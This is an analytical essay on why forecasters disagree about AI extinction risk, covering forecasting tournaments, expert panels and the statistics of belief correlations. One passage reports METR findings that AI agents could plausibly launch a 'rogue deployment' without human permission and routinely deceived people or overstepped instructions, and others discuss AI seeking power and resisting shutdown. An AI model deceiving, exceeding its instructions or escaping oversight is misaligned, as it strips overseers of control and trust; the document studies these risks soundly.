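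| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| METR finds replication and shutdown avoidance | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
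| AI swings a democratic election of its own accord | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

The concerned participants already assumed that a very capable AI could kill everyone, so their main uncertainty was whether people would learn to align it. A theoretical solution to alignment would lower their median risk estimate from 25% to 2%. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance, but it would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics' low estimates evidently depend on AI not seeking power in the first place and on the practical difficulty of wiping out humanity, rather than on alignment theory going well. They therefore wanted to see a dangerous weapon or an AI that had really grabbed power.

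Some common topics of public debate hardly mattered to either side. The median participant in each group would not change their P(doom) at all on learning that the American economy had averaged 4% growth until 2030, or that the US government had required tests of AI systems before release.

Each group's best question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned participants would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would ignore it. This question was the most likely to widen the gap between the groups. The concerned participants would give some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. Either way, two groups that trust different people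 could move apart in response to the same news, which bears on whether bundles of opinions come from social influence.

### Four lasting differences

The written arguments and longer-range forecasts revealed four differences that no event before 2030 was likely to settle.

Both groups thought AI would probably catch up with people, but they expected very different things to happen afterwards. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said "never". Sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to improve slowly and firms to take years to adopt each advance. The concerned group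 replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research and could act on the physical world through computers and human helpers. This is closer to a disagreement about takeoff speed than about timelines, although agreement about 2100 doesn't rule out disagreement about earlier dates.

They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Their estimates for people using AI to cause extinction were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals, few of which require killing everybody, and that systems trained on human data would probably pick up human values. Concerned participants thought that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to take resources from people and stop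 them interfering, and that a goal that looks safe in training might change in new circumstances.

Part of the disagreement also comes from the strict definition of catastrophe, because killing everyone, including people in remote places, would be difficult. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median sceptic's estimate rose to 1%, about ten times their P(doom). The concerned group's median was 32%, so the two groups still differed about thirtyfold.

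Finally, sceptics had more confidence in society's response. They thought dangers would show up early and people would react. Concerned participants pointed to commercial and political pressure to move fast, and one called the leading laboratories reckless. 80,000 Hours adds that sceptics generally saw the world as more resilient. Sceptics gave a median 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, by choice or because of the cost, against 4% in the concerned group.

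Forecasts of policy don't show the same difference so clearly. In the ten-minute round, the median concerned participant gave a 65% chance that the US would be carrying out at least four of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, against 15% among sceptics. In the longer round, which required at least five of the twelve, the figures were 36% for the concerned group and 50% for the sceptics. Carrying out at least five policies can't be more likely than carrying out at least four, so the sceptics' 15% and 50% can hardly both be right, and it's unclear which group expected more regulation. Someone pessimistic about institutions may also expect many AI laws, if they think AI will be alarming enough to prompt them but the laws won't work.

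Three of these four differences, those over takeoff speed, goal-directedness and institutional competence, correspond to beliefs in the bundle. Alignment difficulty also came up constantly in the arguments, though it showed less clearly in the forecasts. The fourth difference, over how hard it would be to kill everyone, is not in the bundle. It is perhaps underrated, because someone could accept the whole pessimistic bundle and still have a low P(doom) as this study defines it.

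Across the 22 participants, expecting explosive economic growth went with a high P(doom), but not because everyone treated growth as a sign of danger. The concerned group gave a median 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%, and every sceptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's. Yet six of the eleven concerned participants said that such growth would *lower* their P(doom), one of them because it would mean humanity had probably built superhuman AI and survived the year. Among all 22, ten would raise their P(doom), eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it.

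The sceptics also thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, and multiplied the probabilities to get a small number, whereas the concerned participants thought survival would require many things to go right. The concerned participants were more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted examples and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has.

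### Near agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period, a thousand years. These outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of them, and the median sceptic 30%.

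| Median chance of a bad outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

The longer period explains most of the agreement. Up to 2100, the wider definition reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts, but the gap is still 27 percentage points. The agreement is also less useful than it sounds, because someone who expects disaster by 2050 would want to do very different things now from someone who expects it in 2600.

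These figures count against the idea that the groups differ mainly in a general feeling of doom. If the world reaches 2100 without one of these outcomes, the medians imply that the concerned group would see only about a 6% chance of one in the following nine centuries, compared with roughly a quarter to a third for the sceptics. A generally pessimistic group would be expected to stay pessimistic about the centuries after 2100. A belief that humanity faces a single dangerous transition, and will be much safer if it survives, would explain the pattern better. Several sceptics also objected to that label, and one said they would regard even a 1% risk as high.

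### How far the results reach

With 11 people in each group, a median can depend heavily on one or two answers, and many of the cruxes can't be reliably ranked against each other. Some answers were also unstable. The concerned group's median P(doom) if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37% in their ten-minute forecasts and 17% in their hour-long ones. People also may not predict their own reactions well. Concerned participants mostly said that new policies would change their estimates little, but several lowered their estimates that same spring because politicians had started paying attention.

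Nobody measured how the cruxes relate to one another, which is a bigger problem for the question of bundles. Participants never said how likely one event would be if another happened, or what they would think if several happened together. So we can't tell whether someone who learned that AI can evade shutdown would also expect it to start improving itself.

Correlating the answers across the 22 participants wouldn't solve this, because the organisers chose people for their extreme views. Suppose takeoff speed and alignment difficulty both affect P(doom), but people's views on the two are unrelated in the wider population. People who are pessimistic about both would have the highest P(doom), and people who are optimistic about both the lowest. Recruiting only from these two ends would leave out people with mixed views and so create a strong correlation. The study is much better evidence of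 what divides committed opponents than of how common they are. Even within the groups, people disagreed so much about the cruxes that Rosenberg and colleagues doubt the study measured just two sets of views.

### Where the best shared crux stands

The METR question is still open. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

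Whether that comes close to a "yes" depends on what "avoid deactivation" means. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had argued that, on one reading, this condition is much harder to meet than the other two, because a leading model needs specialised hardware and moving it would take a team of engineers. On the easier reading, the sceptics' median forecast of 1% now looks too low. Even so, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of agents taking egregious steps to gain long-term power, although agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to get through hard tasks. A sceptic could therefore accept all of METR's findings and still doubt that AI will want to take over.

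## Are there separate camps or a continuum?

The adversarial collaboration had two distinct groups because its organisers recruited from the two ends of the range of opinion. In a wider population, estimates of P(doom) could also bunch near 0% and 100% even if the underlying beliefs varied continuously, because combining several beliefs into one probability magnifies the differences between people.

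### How moderate differences compound

Suppose a catastrophe requires four conditions, and a person estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each condition 0.8 gets a combined probability of 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Someone who gives each 0.2 gets 0.0016. A person with mixed views, who gives two conditions 0.8 and the other two 0.2, gets 0.026.

Now imagine a population in which, on every condition, half the people say 0.8 and half say 0.2. If people's answers on the four conditions are unrelated, only one person in eight is pessimistic or optimistic about all four, and the most common P(doom) is 0.026. If the answers are perfectly correlated, everyone's P(doom) is either 0.41 or 0.0016. Correlation also raises the average P(doom) from 0.06 to 0.21, even though the average answer on each condition is 0.5 in both cases.

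*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts instead from four ways humanity could survive. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy us, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). If it does, its goals might still be harmless (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Doom in the next few thousand years requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Doom here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and AI dominance so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices.

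The table gives the chance of success that five imaginary people assign to each story.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
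| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for each story differ only ninefold. Much smaller differences could produce the gap between the two groups of forecasters in the adversarial collaboration. With four stories, an 81.4% chance of success for each gives a P(doom) of 0.12%, the sceptics' final median, and a 33% chance for each gives 20%, the concerned group's median.

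The arithmetic is the same as in an argument that multiplies conditions for doom, since the failure of each story is one of the conditions. The two arguments differ in which side has to defend its numbers. Someone may readily say that AI probably won't want to kill everyone, yet hesitate to say that oversight is 90% likely to work for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues think the problems with each story make the strong optimist's confidence unjustified, and that P(doom) is at least about 5%.

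It makes much more difference whether someone thinks survival requires several successes, as many of the concerned forecasters did. Suppose two people both give each of four steps an 80% chance of going right, but disagree about how the steps combine. One thinks survival requires all four to go right, so her P(doom) is 59%. The other thinks doom requires all four to go wrong, so his is 0.16%.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent. If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of failing, P(doom) is 6.25% if the failures are independent and 50% if all four would fail for the same reason. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent, but they also note that an AI in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to align and to oversee. Someone who expects such a conflict therefore has a good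 reason to be pessimistic about both alignment and oversight.

### Two peaks without two camps

The effect of correlation is easier to see in log-odds, a scale on which influences add up. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6.

Suppose each person's log-odds of doom are the sum of four terms, one for each belief. Across people, each term follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.6, so its variance is 0.36. If r is the correlation between any two terms, the variance of the sum is

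v = 4 × 0.36 + 12 × 0.36 × r = 1.44 + 4.32r

v is 1.44 with no correlation and 3.6 with a correlation of 0.5. In both cases the distribution of log-odds has a single peak at zero and falls off smoothly on either side, so the population has no camps.

The distribution of probabilities can still have two peaks. Call the log-odds L. Since p changes with L at the rate p(1 − p), the density of people at probability p is the density at L divided by p(1 − p). To find the peaks, take the logarithm of this and differentiate with respect to L:

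d/dL [−L²/(2v) − ln p − ln(1 − p)] = −L/v + (2p − 1)

At a peak or trough, this equals zero, so 2p − 1 = L/v. Plotted against L, the left side is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with a slope of 1/2 and then flattens out. The right side is a straight line with a slope of 1/v. They always meet at L = 0, where P(doom) is 50%. If the line is at least as steep as the curve there, they meet nowhere else, and 50% is the only peak. If 1/v is less than 1/2, the curve starts out steeper than the line but flattens, so they meet again once on each side of L = 0. 50% is then a trough between two peaks. So the distribution of P(doom) has two peaks whenever v is greater than 2.

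In this example, a correlation of just 0.13 is enough to produce two peaks. With a correlation of 0.5, the peaks lie at about 3% and 97%, where the density of people is about 1.6 times that at 50%. This happens because converting log-odds to probabilities compresses the ends of the scale. Log-odds from −0.5 to 0.5 cover probabilities from 38% to 62%, while log-odds from −4 to −3 cover only 1.8% to 4.7%, so people in the second range are concentrated in a much narrower span of probabilities.

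Two peaks are harder to produce when opinion isn't centred on 50%, as is the case for AI risk. If the median P(doom) is 5%, a second peak appears only when the variance exceeds about 6.4, and it appears near 90%. Even if perfectly correlated, the four terms above give a variance of only 5.76. A clear second peak in a population with a low median would therefore be better evidence of a separate group, although a large variance could also produce it.

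### What would show real camps

A different population can have the same correlations. In this one, half the people average −0.42 on each of the four terms and the other half average +0.42. Within each half, the terms are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.42. Across the whole population, each term again has a standard deviation of 0.6, and any two terms correlate at 0.5.

| | Unrelated beliefs | One continuum | Two camps |
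|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between beliefs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance of log-odds | 1.44 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Peaks in P(doom) | 50% | 3% and 97% | 9% and 91% |
| Peaks in log-odds | one | one | two |
| People with a P(doom) of 40% to 60% | 26% | 17% | 6% |

A histogram of P(doom) has two peaks whether the population is a continuum or two camps, so researchers should also look at log-odds. Looking at a single belief wouldn't help much, because the two camps overlap so much that their answers form one flat-topped hump. The gap shows only when the answers on all four beliefs are added together, because adding them partly cancels the differences within each camp but not the difference between the camps.

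Statisticians have two kinds of model for these cases. In a factor model, each answer depends on the person's position on a continuous scale, plus some noise. In a mixture model, each person belongs to one of several groups, and answers vary around the group's average. As the example shows, both can fit a table of correlations equally well, so choosing between them requires the full pattern of answers.

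One simple check is to split people at the middle of their total score and recalculate the correlations within each half. In the two-camp population, they fall to about zero because camp membership was the only thing linking the beliefs. In the continuum, they stay at about 0.17 because a moderately worried person still differs from a very worried one on every belief. The check needs a big sample. Field's survey would leave about 55 people in each half, few enough that chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.17.

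A dip test checks directly for two peaks. It measures how far the observed distribution is from the closest single-peaked one, then estimates how often a sample from a single-peaked population would be at least that far off. The test can detect peaks that don't reflect separate camps, because many people round their answers to 1%, 10% or 50%, and some say 50% when they mean that they have no idea.

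None of these methods can correct for recruiting a sample from the extremes, as the adversarial collaboration did. A milder version of the same problem can arise when most of a sample comes from one community and the rest from another, as Field's did with machine learning researchers and a safety fellowship.

### A panel that didn't recruit by opinion

The best available sample of experts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025 and plans to run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves. The 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The organisers chose most of them for credentials such as citations, highly rated papers, or work at leading companies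 and think tanks. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The Institute pays the experts and offers prizes for accuracy.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and for differences in age, employer and other characteristics, and the typical median forecast didn't change. If people with these ties had been a separate camp on AI progress, cutting their influence by more than half should have changed it. This is only a rough check, because the other corrections, such as doubling the influence of people at top AI laboratories, could have cancelled out the change.

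For most quantities, experts give a median forecast and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. This lets Murphy and colleagues split the total variance of the forecasts in two:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts

Across all such questions, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For example, when experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half had median forecasts between 9% and 30%, and the typical expert's own range was 9% to 28%. So an expert will often consider a colleague's differing forecast quite possible.

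An even split of the variance between disagreement and uncertainty is compatible with separate camps, though it might suggest a continuum. Suppose the experts formed two equal camps and everyone in a camp made the same forecast, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. If disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance, the two curves would overlap so much that their sum would barely dip in the middle.

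The published percentiles are more informative. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The middle half of experts ranged from 30% to 81%, and the middle 80% from 15% to 95%. In log-odds, the wider range is 2.0 times as wide as the narrower one. That ratio would be 1.9 for a single bell curve and about 1.4 for the two-camp population above, so these answers look much more like a continuum. But a narrow gap might not show up in so few percentiles, and opinions about mathematics may be distributed differently from opinions about extinction.

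The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel started repeating its questions in its eighth wave. The repeated answers may eventually show whether people who change one forecast also change their others.

### Professions and superforecasters

If camps exist, they don't seem to follow professional lines. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four professions on 68 forecasts about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that economists are not systematically more sceptical than company employees, contrary to the popular view.

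The categories are broad, though, and averaging can hide differences within them. The policy group's average may not represent anyone in it, because the group includes people from both the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risks from AI, and AI Now, which focuses on the power of technology companies and present harms.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. They surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. The experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because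 they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. People can therefore agree about the speed of progress and still be far apart on its consequences, as many of the concerned and sceptical forecasters were.

Superforecasters and experts were also close on LEAP's questions about progress. The two groups didn't differ significantly on 69% of the forecasts, and in a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert would expect more progress about 55% of the time. The largest gaps went in both directions. Superforecasters expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while experts expected 20%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. If each group had one general attitude to AI progress, you'd expect the same group to give the lower forecast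 on both questions.

In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. The participants and the year were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it again suggests that people who agree about progress don't necessarily agree about danger. People can also reach similar forecasts for very different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in LEAP's fourth wave, some forecasters attributed the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to greatly increase companies' revenues. Grouping people only by their forecasts could put both in the same camp.

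Murphy and colleagues plan to look for "schools of thought", meaning clusters of people who answer many questions similarly. The first three waves had no questions about alignment or extinction, and their results don't include correlations between questions, so they provide little evidence about the whole bundle of opinions on AI risk.

### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's question on the overall speed of AI progress looks the most useful for finding camps. It describes scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the report's original figures, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

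*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the survey's slow scenario involves a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can do about half of eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Offering this as the lowest option could push everyone's idea of slow progress upwards. A co-author of the report replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, which leaves room for even slower progress. He added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

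A second objection is that the numbers aren't probabilities, because respondents were predicting what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Predicting that 30% will choose "slow" doesn't mean giving slow progress a 30% chance, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55% chance of winning. The Institute accepted this and had corrected the report by December 2025. The report now describes the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

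Asking experts to predict the panel's answers can encourage honesty by reducing the pressure to give a respectable answer, as a commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) pointed out. But such questions are poorly suited to finding camps. An expert convinced that progress will be rapid and one convinced that it will be slow may both predict that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the first because she expects her colleagues to be stubborn and the second because he thinks they are easily impressed. The middle half of experts gave the rapid scenario between 10% and 30%, and this narrow range could conceal much larger differences in what they expect to happen. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities directly.

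### Estimates of extinction risk

Participants in the tournament did estimate the chance of extinction directly. Half of the 88 superforecasters put it below 0.4%. Their estimates are widely spread on a logarithmic scale, though they look like a united camp on an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%. The highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. The 29 AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, apart from two that were much lower. Neither group splits neatly in two, although with 29 people a gap would have to be large to stand out.

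Very low estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an experiment in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. A difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion may therefore have little to do with what two people believe about AI, and is a poor reason to place them in separate camps.

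### More than two groups

People who know the field well often see several groups, rather than the two that researchers look for in surveys. The AI researcher Richard Ngo sorted people who work on alignment into five clusters. The first, around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks doom is very likely because AI systems will tend to seek power and deceive people. A "structural risk" cluster also thinks doom is more likely than not, but worries more about competition and the interaction of many AI systems. Researchers around Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley, are more hopeful than either group but also focus on AI that seeks power. A "prosaic" cluster prefers experiments on existing systems to theoretical arguments, and a "mainstream" cluster stays closest to ordinary machine learning and tends to worry more about misuse.

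These are one person's impressions, and they leave out everyone who thinks alignment isn't worth working on. But if the clusters are real, the first two would have similar P(doom) while disagreeing about where the danger comes from. A survey that measured only P(doom), or placed people on a single scale from optimism to pessimism, would miss that difference. Questions about competition between companies and about AI systems' own goals would distinguish them better.

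## Which of these beliefs should go together?

A correlation between two beliefs is suspicious only if it is stronger than the arguments connecting them would justify. Someone who expects a fast takeoff and concludes that there won't be time to fix mistakes in alignment may be reasoning well. Heninger suspected that opinions on AI risk correlate more broadly than good reasoning can explain, and that many people's answers come from a "general factor of doom".

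### Heninger's argument

The argument starts with seemingly unrelated questions about one danger. For climate change, Heninger suggested asking how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the US will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the upper atmosphere scattered 2% of sunlight. Someone who worked out each answer separately would probably find some good news and some bad. If people who are gloomy about one question tend to be gloomy about all of them, they are probably answering from an overall sense of how bad things are.

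His nine questions about AI, slightly shortened, are:

- How long will it take to develop AGI?
- How abrupt will the takeoff be?
- How fragile are good values? (Would a slightly different ethical system be almost as good?)
- How hard is it to teach an AI a value system?
- How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down?
- Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
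- How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
- How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
- How hard is it to implement and enforce that governance?

People can reasonably disagree about which of these answers should correlate. One person might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect correlations within each group but not between them. Another might think AI systems will resemble people, so aligning an AI and governing a company are similarly hard. Given these different views, Heninger thought it would be surprising if answers to all nine questions correlated, and that if they did, a general factor would be the likely cause. He compared it to the halo effect, where one good or bad impression of a person affects every other judgement of them. But he thought it felt less like an emotional response, because people have detailed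 arguments for why the future will be very good or very bad.

He also looked at three pairs of answers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the answers within each pair didn't look correlated. The first pair was the expected date of human-level AI and the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years later. The second was the chance of human-level AI within 20 years and the chance of vastly smarter AI soon after it. The third was the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of extinction from losing control of it. Every pair includes a timeline, so this check couldn't show whether takeoff speed correlates with alignment difficulty, or either of them with institutions. Heninger didn't think the check was very relevant. He was interested in safety researchers, and he couldn't tell whether the machine learning researchers had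 several detailed models of the future or none.

One commenter replied that the nine questions are mostly about the same underlying model, so a person with a coherent model should give correlated answers. The commenter then answered all nine. Six answers were gloomy. The three hopeful ones were that teaching an AI values isn't hard, that simple failures will come first, and that designing good governance is relatively easy. Someone going only on a feeling of doom would probably have given nine gloomy answers. But the commenter thought none of the three hopeful answers would make much difference, as you'd expect from someone who had settled on the conclusion beforehand.

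Another commenter suggested what the model might be. Many worried people expect current research to produce AGI by default, with little warning. This would explain their pessimism about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination. It wouldn't explain why the same people often think that a frightening accident would change nobody's behaviour, that someone will build AGI despite a serious effort to prevent it, that narrow AI has no strategic importance, and that computing power will keep getting cheaper on trend. Kokotajlo agreed that these beliefs should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, so they would make a better test than most of Heninger's nine.

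### What the climate experts thought

The survey that prompted the essay is poor evidence for a general factor. *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change* (Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, 2019) reports a survey of 723 climate negotiators and scientists about reflecting sunlight into space to cool the Earth. Of those with an opinion, 53% wanted at least moderately more investment in research on it, and 64% would favour large-scale use in a climate emergency.

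Experts who expected severe global damage were less supportive of geoengineering, as Heninger reported. Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that this surprised her and Zitzelsberger too. But experts who expected severe damage in their home countries were more supportive. In one version of the analysis, which counts "don't know" as unsupportive and adjusts for other differences between respondents, those who expected very bad effects worldwide were 18 percentage points less likely to support more research, while those who expected very bad effects at home were 24 points more likely to support it. Both expectations are pessimistic, so general pessimism can't explain why one is associated with less support and the other with more.

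A commenter on Heninger's essay suggested that many of these experts prefer cutting emissions and see geoengineering as a rival solution. The more they worry about the climate, the more they want emissions cut and the less they want a distraction. The same could happen with AI, where someone who puts their hope in technical research might be pessimistic about regulation. Optimism about alignment would then go with pessimism about institutions, the reverse of the usual pattern.

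People can also move in the direction Heninger expected. SRM360, a website about reflecting sunlight, describes a later *New Scientist* survey in which one in three researchers said poor progress in cutting emissions had made them more supportive of research into the method. So pessimists may be less supportive than optimists even though some people become more supportive as they grow more pessimistic.

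### Timelines and takeoff

Kokotajlo also objected directly to Heninger, saying that timelines, takeoff speed and P(doom) should be heavily correlated. He was surprised that people's views on them weren't more closely linked. Short timelines, like a fast takeoff, leave the world less time to prepare.

It is less clear whether short timelines should go with a fast takeoff. Christiano argues that a slow takeoff makes timelines shorter. If AI has large effects before it reaches human level, those weaker systems will speed up research, and human-level AI will arrive earlier. Kokotajlo accepts this but thinks a different effect is stronger. We don't know how much computing power it takes to train an AGI, and the less it takes, the sooner AI will reach human level and the faster it will improve from there.

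Some invented numbers show how both can be right:

| Training requirement | Length of takeoff | Time until human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 year | 10 years |
| Low | 4 years | 7 years |
| High | 5 years | 30 years |
| High | 10 years | 24 years |

For a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival, as Christiano argues. Across all four cases, though, a slower takeoff goes with a later arrival (the correlation is about 0.6). Someone who learns that takeoff will be slow should shorten her timeline if she already knows that the requirement is low, but lengthen it if she has no idea what the requirement is. So a survey of sensible people could find a correlation in either direction, depending on what they disagree about.

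People may not mean the same thing by "takeoff". Christiano's argument is about AI's effects before it reaches human level, while others measure takeoff from the point when it does. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen lists takeoff speed as one of the bad concepts widely used in AI safety, because it is so unclear.

### The six pairs

The four beliefs in the bundle make six pairs, and the arguments connecting them vary a lot in strength.

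*Goal-directedness and alignment difficulty* are the most closely linked. An AI with its own aims has a reason to resist correction, which makes it harder to fix, so a person who expects AI to remain a tool has one less reason to think alignment is hard. Goal-directedness doesn't make alignment hard by definition, though, since an AI could pursue exactly the aims its developers intended across many situations.

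A *fast takeoff* should make *alignment* harder in practice, though not necessarily in principle, because researchers would have less time to learn from systems that are stronger than today's but not yet dangerous. But if alignment is very hard, developers may hesitate to build a successor they can't control, which would slow the takeoff.

A fast takeoff gives institutions less time to respond, but it doesn't make them less competent in general. Someone who expects governments to fail because everything will happen in six months should still think they could handle a slower problem. If she also expects them to bungle a thirty-year transition, her doubt doesn't come from takeoff speed. Doubt about institutions could even be a reason to expect gradual change, since clumsy institutions can slow the spread of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to.

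The link between *takeoff speed and goal-directedness* depends on the assumption that a single variable governs an AI's competence in every domain. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues from humans, who seem to have such a variable. People with more of it are better at mental tasks, and also at achieving their goals and deceiving others. If AI has one too, a sudden jump in ability should bring a sudden jump in the capacity to pursue goals. Without this assumption the link is weak, because a tool can also improve very quickly. Chess programs, for example, far surpassed the best human players without developing any drive to avoid being shut down.

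*Goal-directedness and institutional competence* have no clear link. Whether training gives a neural network its own aims doesn't depend on how well a parliament works. Perhaps reckless companies would build more autonomous systems, but an AI with obvious aims would also give regulators a clearer warning. The link between *alignment difficulty and institutional competence* is hardly more direct, since alignment difficulty is mostly about machines and institutional competence mostly about people.

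The table shows invented correlations based on these judgements, alongside those we'd see if each belief simply correlated at 0.6 with a general feeling of doom.

| Pair | If people follow the arguments | If a general feeling decides |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and alignment | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Takeoff and alignment | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Takeoff and institutions | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Takeoff and goals | 0.20 | 0.36 |
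| Alignment and institutions | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Goals and institutions | 0.08 | 0.36 |

The last two correlations in the middle column aren't zero, even though I assumed no direct link, because takeoff speed affects both beliefs in each pair (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08). Among people who agree about takeoff speed, these correlations would be zero. If a general feeling caused them instead, they would only fall from 0.36 to about 0.26.

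The psychologist Charles Spearman developed a neater test in his work on general intelligence. Four beliefs can be split into two pairs in three ways, and for each split the test multiplies the correlations within the two pairs. If a single source explains all the correlations, each one is the product of the two beliefs' correlations with that source. All three results then multiply the same four numbers, so they must be equal. In the right-hand column, all three are 0.13. In the middle column, goals–alignment times takeoff–institutions is 0.24, while the other two products are each only 0.03.

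Three equal products would show that one source is enough to explain the correlations, but not that the source is a feeling. It could be a belief, such as that AGI will arrive by default with little warning. Heninger suggested checking whether people who are gloomy about AI are also gloomy in other fields, which would help distinguish the two. A gloomy temperament might also affect what someone expects of the Asian monsoon, but a theory of how AI will develop would not.

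### The size of one link

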